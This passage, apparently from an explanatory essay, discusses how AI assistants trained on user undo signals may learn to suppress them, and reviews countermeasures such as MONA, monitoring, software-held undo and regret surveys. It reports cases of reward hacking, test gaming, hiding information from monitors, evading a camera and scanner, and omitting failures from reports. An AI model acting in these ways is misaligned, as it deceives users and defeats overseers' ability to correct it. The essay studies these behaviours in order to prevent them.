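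$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\bar a$ is a harmless default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the state that the delicate thing would have been in after the default.

Suppose an assistant changes a document and writes a persuasive explanation, and 5% of users undo the change. If the software had shown a plain notice instead, 20% would have undone it. The score uses the 20% rate whatever the assistant writes, so the assistant can improve its score by making better changes but not by being more persuasive. However, it also gets no credit for an honest explanation that stops users from undoing good work.

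In a small test, an agent could take a long route to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take a short route for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushed the person. The agent with a path-specific score took the long route, but it took the short one if the person had ended up in the river by accident.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also simulated a service that recommends articles. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to influence people protects them only if they are also safe from accidental influence. Users of a good assistant may stop checking its work because it is usually right, and this method wouldn't prevent that.

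It is also difficult to find out what would have happened after the default. For a single message, a developer could find out by showing the plain notice to a random group of users. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments alone generally aren't enough when effects build up over several steps, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

### Stopping plans that span several steps

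An agent can also suppress reversals by preparing the ground early. For example, it might make other files depend on a doubtful change, so that by the end of the session undoing the change is too much trouble. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to prevent plans of this kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes that credit and adds an overseer's judgement:

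$$\text{Ordinary: } r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i} r_j\Big] \qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $\gamma$ is how much future rewards count. Under MONA, $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. The agent can still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would. So training doesn't reward an early step for making a later undo harder, unless the overseer approves of that step.

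Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote easy tests and poor programs | Earned less reward but wrote better programs |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hid the nationality in the tone of the rewrite | Decided without using nationality |
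| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The first two tasks used versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a small grid. In the loan task, the model described identical finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, because the artificial data favored Welsh applicants. Using the team's published data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that one type of agent cheated on the camera task in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training and in none after MONA.

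MONA gives up any good strategy that the overseer can't recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first thought was a mistake. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought detecting and fixing reward hacking would usually be enough.

The loss in performance may be larger if the overseer is a trained model. Heath replaced perfect approval in the camera task with learned approval. The best version didn't cheat, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These were small pilots with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so much of the gap may be due to too little training.

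MONA is also poorly suited to learning from later reversals, because the overseer's approval must not depend on what happened. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent again learned to hide the nationality. Hindsight simulation shows the evaluator what happened, so it can catch a false claim about a television. MONA can't, because the lie takes only one step. Leaving a failure out of a report also takes only one step, so MONA does little about this simplest form of concealment.

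### Reversals as a monitor

The most cautious way to use reversals is to monitor them and never train on them. Reversal rates are quick and easy to measure. With about 4,000 outputs from each of two versions, a developer has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%. A rise could mean that the new version is worse or that more experienced programmers are using it.

Farquhar and colleagues use a hypothetical example to explain the danger of training against a monitor. An agent that is supposed to make money starts emailing malicious software, and a simple scanner catches it. If the developer then trains the agent to avoid setting off the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code instead of not sending it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

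The loan experiment shows that a model can get around a monitor, but not that the monitor's penalty taught it to. The model hid the nationality while the monitor penalized any mention of it, but it still did so when the penalty was accidentally reversed to reward mentions. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

Keeping reversals out of the reward isn't enough to prevent suppression if the developer still uses them to choose which model to release. A developer who trains 20 versions and always picks the one with the fewest reversals is also selecting for suppression, only more slowly. So are engineers who keep adjusting a model until the alarm stops. A model trained only on thumbs-up ratings may also learn to hide its mistakes, which would lower the reversal rate even though nobody trained on reversals.

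The developer also loses a lot of information. Reversals can reveal faults that no test covers, and an overall reversal rate can't be used to teach an assistant what one manager likes. Developers can recover some of this information by training a model to imitate only the text that users wrote as replacements. The model is then not rewarded for an output that nobody corrected. It will still copy half-finished edits, but this training gives it less incentive to discourage people from editing.

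### Keeping undo out of the model's hands

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that any sufficiently capable agent benefits from making people less likely to override it if it regards its goal as settled. This applies even when the goal is benevolent, because the agent can manage people's decisions without harming them. Clark describes alignment work as keeping the human veto "cheap to pay and expensive to evade." Ordinary software can help make the veto hard to evade.

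The software, rather than the assistant, should save a restore point before each action, set the time limit for cancelling, and display the undo button. If the software holds each email until the manager has had it on her screen for 30 seconds, the assistant that scored best by sending emails while she slept no longer gains anything by doing so. Urgent emails would have to wait until morning, so she might want to exempt some clients, but that should be her decision, not the assistant's.

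The software should also let users undo changes separately, so that they don't have to keep a bad change to preserve a good one. When an action can't be undone, the log should record that, instead of counting the action as one the user kept.

Failure reports need similar protection. Everitt and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. An assistant that writes the only report on its own work can also appear to have succeeded when it failed. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, only the assistant could see that the tool had failed. If the software had shown every user "Booking failed", the assistant would have gained nothing by leaving the failure out of its report.

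In the file-deletion example, if the software tells the user which system the code suits, the user can approve exactly the two good cases. Asking is then worth 2 on average, more than the 1.75 from sometimes acting without permission. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user only some of the missing information can make the best assistant ask less often, so a partial report isn't always an improvement.

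The case for these measures rests on theory and on incidents such as the deleted Replit database, since none of the experiments described so far compared models trained with different undo systems. The measures may also fail if an agent has enough access to the computer to change the restore points. Software can report that a booking failed, but not that the assistant booked the wrong week. Showing users every error wouldn't work either, because agents often recover from errors and users would soon ignore the messages. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email that the client has already read.

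### Asking people about regret

The most direct check is to choose outputs at random, wait a few weeks and ask the users whether they would have been better off if they or the assistant had acted differently. The sample has to include people who reversed nothing. Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to two versions of an assistant and gets these results per 1,000 outputs:

| | Old version | New version |
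|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 100 | 50 |
| Reversed and regretted | 80 | 40 |
| Kept and regretted | 120 | 160 |
| Regretted in total | 200 | 200 |

Reversals have halved but regret is still 20%, which indicates signal suppression. If the developer surveyed only people who had reversed something, 80% would report regret for both versions, and the developer would not see the problem.

The sample should still include people who reversed something, because reversals can halve while regret stays level even without suppression. This would have happened if half of the old version's 100 reversals had been false alarms and the new version had eliminated them. The share of reversals that reflected regret would then have risen from 50% to 100%, instead of staying at 80%.

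The survey has to be large enough to rule out the good explanation, which is that regret halved too, from 20% to 10%. Suppose regret really hasn't changed, and the developer wants an 80% chance that a 95% confidence interval will exclude a fall that large. The number of answers needed for each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{d^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.32}{0.1^2} \approx 250$$

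where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two regret rates, both 0.2, and $d$ is the fall to rule out. If a quarter of users reply, the developer has to ask about 1,000 people per version. Ruling out a fall of 5 points takes about 1,000 answers per version instead of 250. If only 2% of outputs cause regret, ruling out a fall to 1% takes about 3,100. Each person should answer about only one output, because several answers from the same person aren't independent.

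Who replies to the survey matters as much as how many people reply. Suppose 20% of users have regrets. If 40% of them reply and only 20% of the other users do, measured regret will be 33%. Two versions of the assistant can still be compared if this bias is the same for both. But if the new version drives regretful users away, so that only 20% of them reply, measured regret will fall from 33% to 20% even though nothing has improved. The developer should also try to reach people who have stopped using the assistant.

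The survey can't detect regret that the assistant has talked people out of, or harm that they never discover. Independent reviewers could look for undiscovered harm by checking a sample of the same outputs against the software's records. The developer also must not use the survey answers to train the model or choose between versions. Otherwise a model could score better on the survey without doing better work.

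### Consent and privacy in the follow-up

To ask about an output weeks later, the developer has to keep a record linking the output to a person. This reduces privacy, so the developer should ask permission before keeping the record, explain what the survey is for, and let people refuse without losing any features. The developer needs to keep the link only for people it has sampled, and can delete it once they answer or the deadline passes.

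A survey invitation can reveal what the user discussed with the assistant. A person who asked about a frightening symptom may not want an email about it to appear on a shared computer. Asking inside the product is safer, if the subject isn't named until the user opens the question. The developer shouldn't keep deleted conversations for the survey, even though it will miss some regret as a result. Conversations also contain information about other people who never agreed to take part, such as the manager's client, so reviewers should see only as much of the text as they need.

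A standard survey method called randomized response offers more protection. Each person's device privately flips a coin, then sends the real answer on heads and a random yes or no on tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is real, but the developer can still estimate the overall rate. If 20% of people have regrets, about 35% of the answers will be "yes". The extra randomness raises the number of answers needed for each version from about 250 to about 1,430, but a company with millions of users can easily collect that many.
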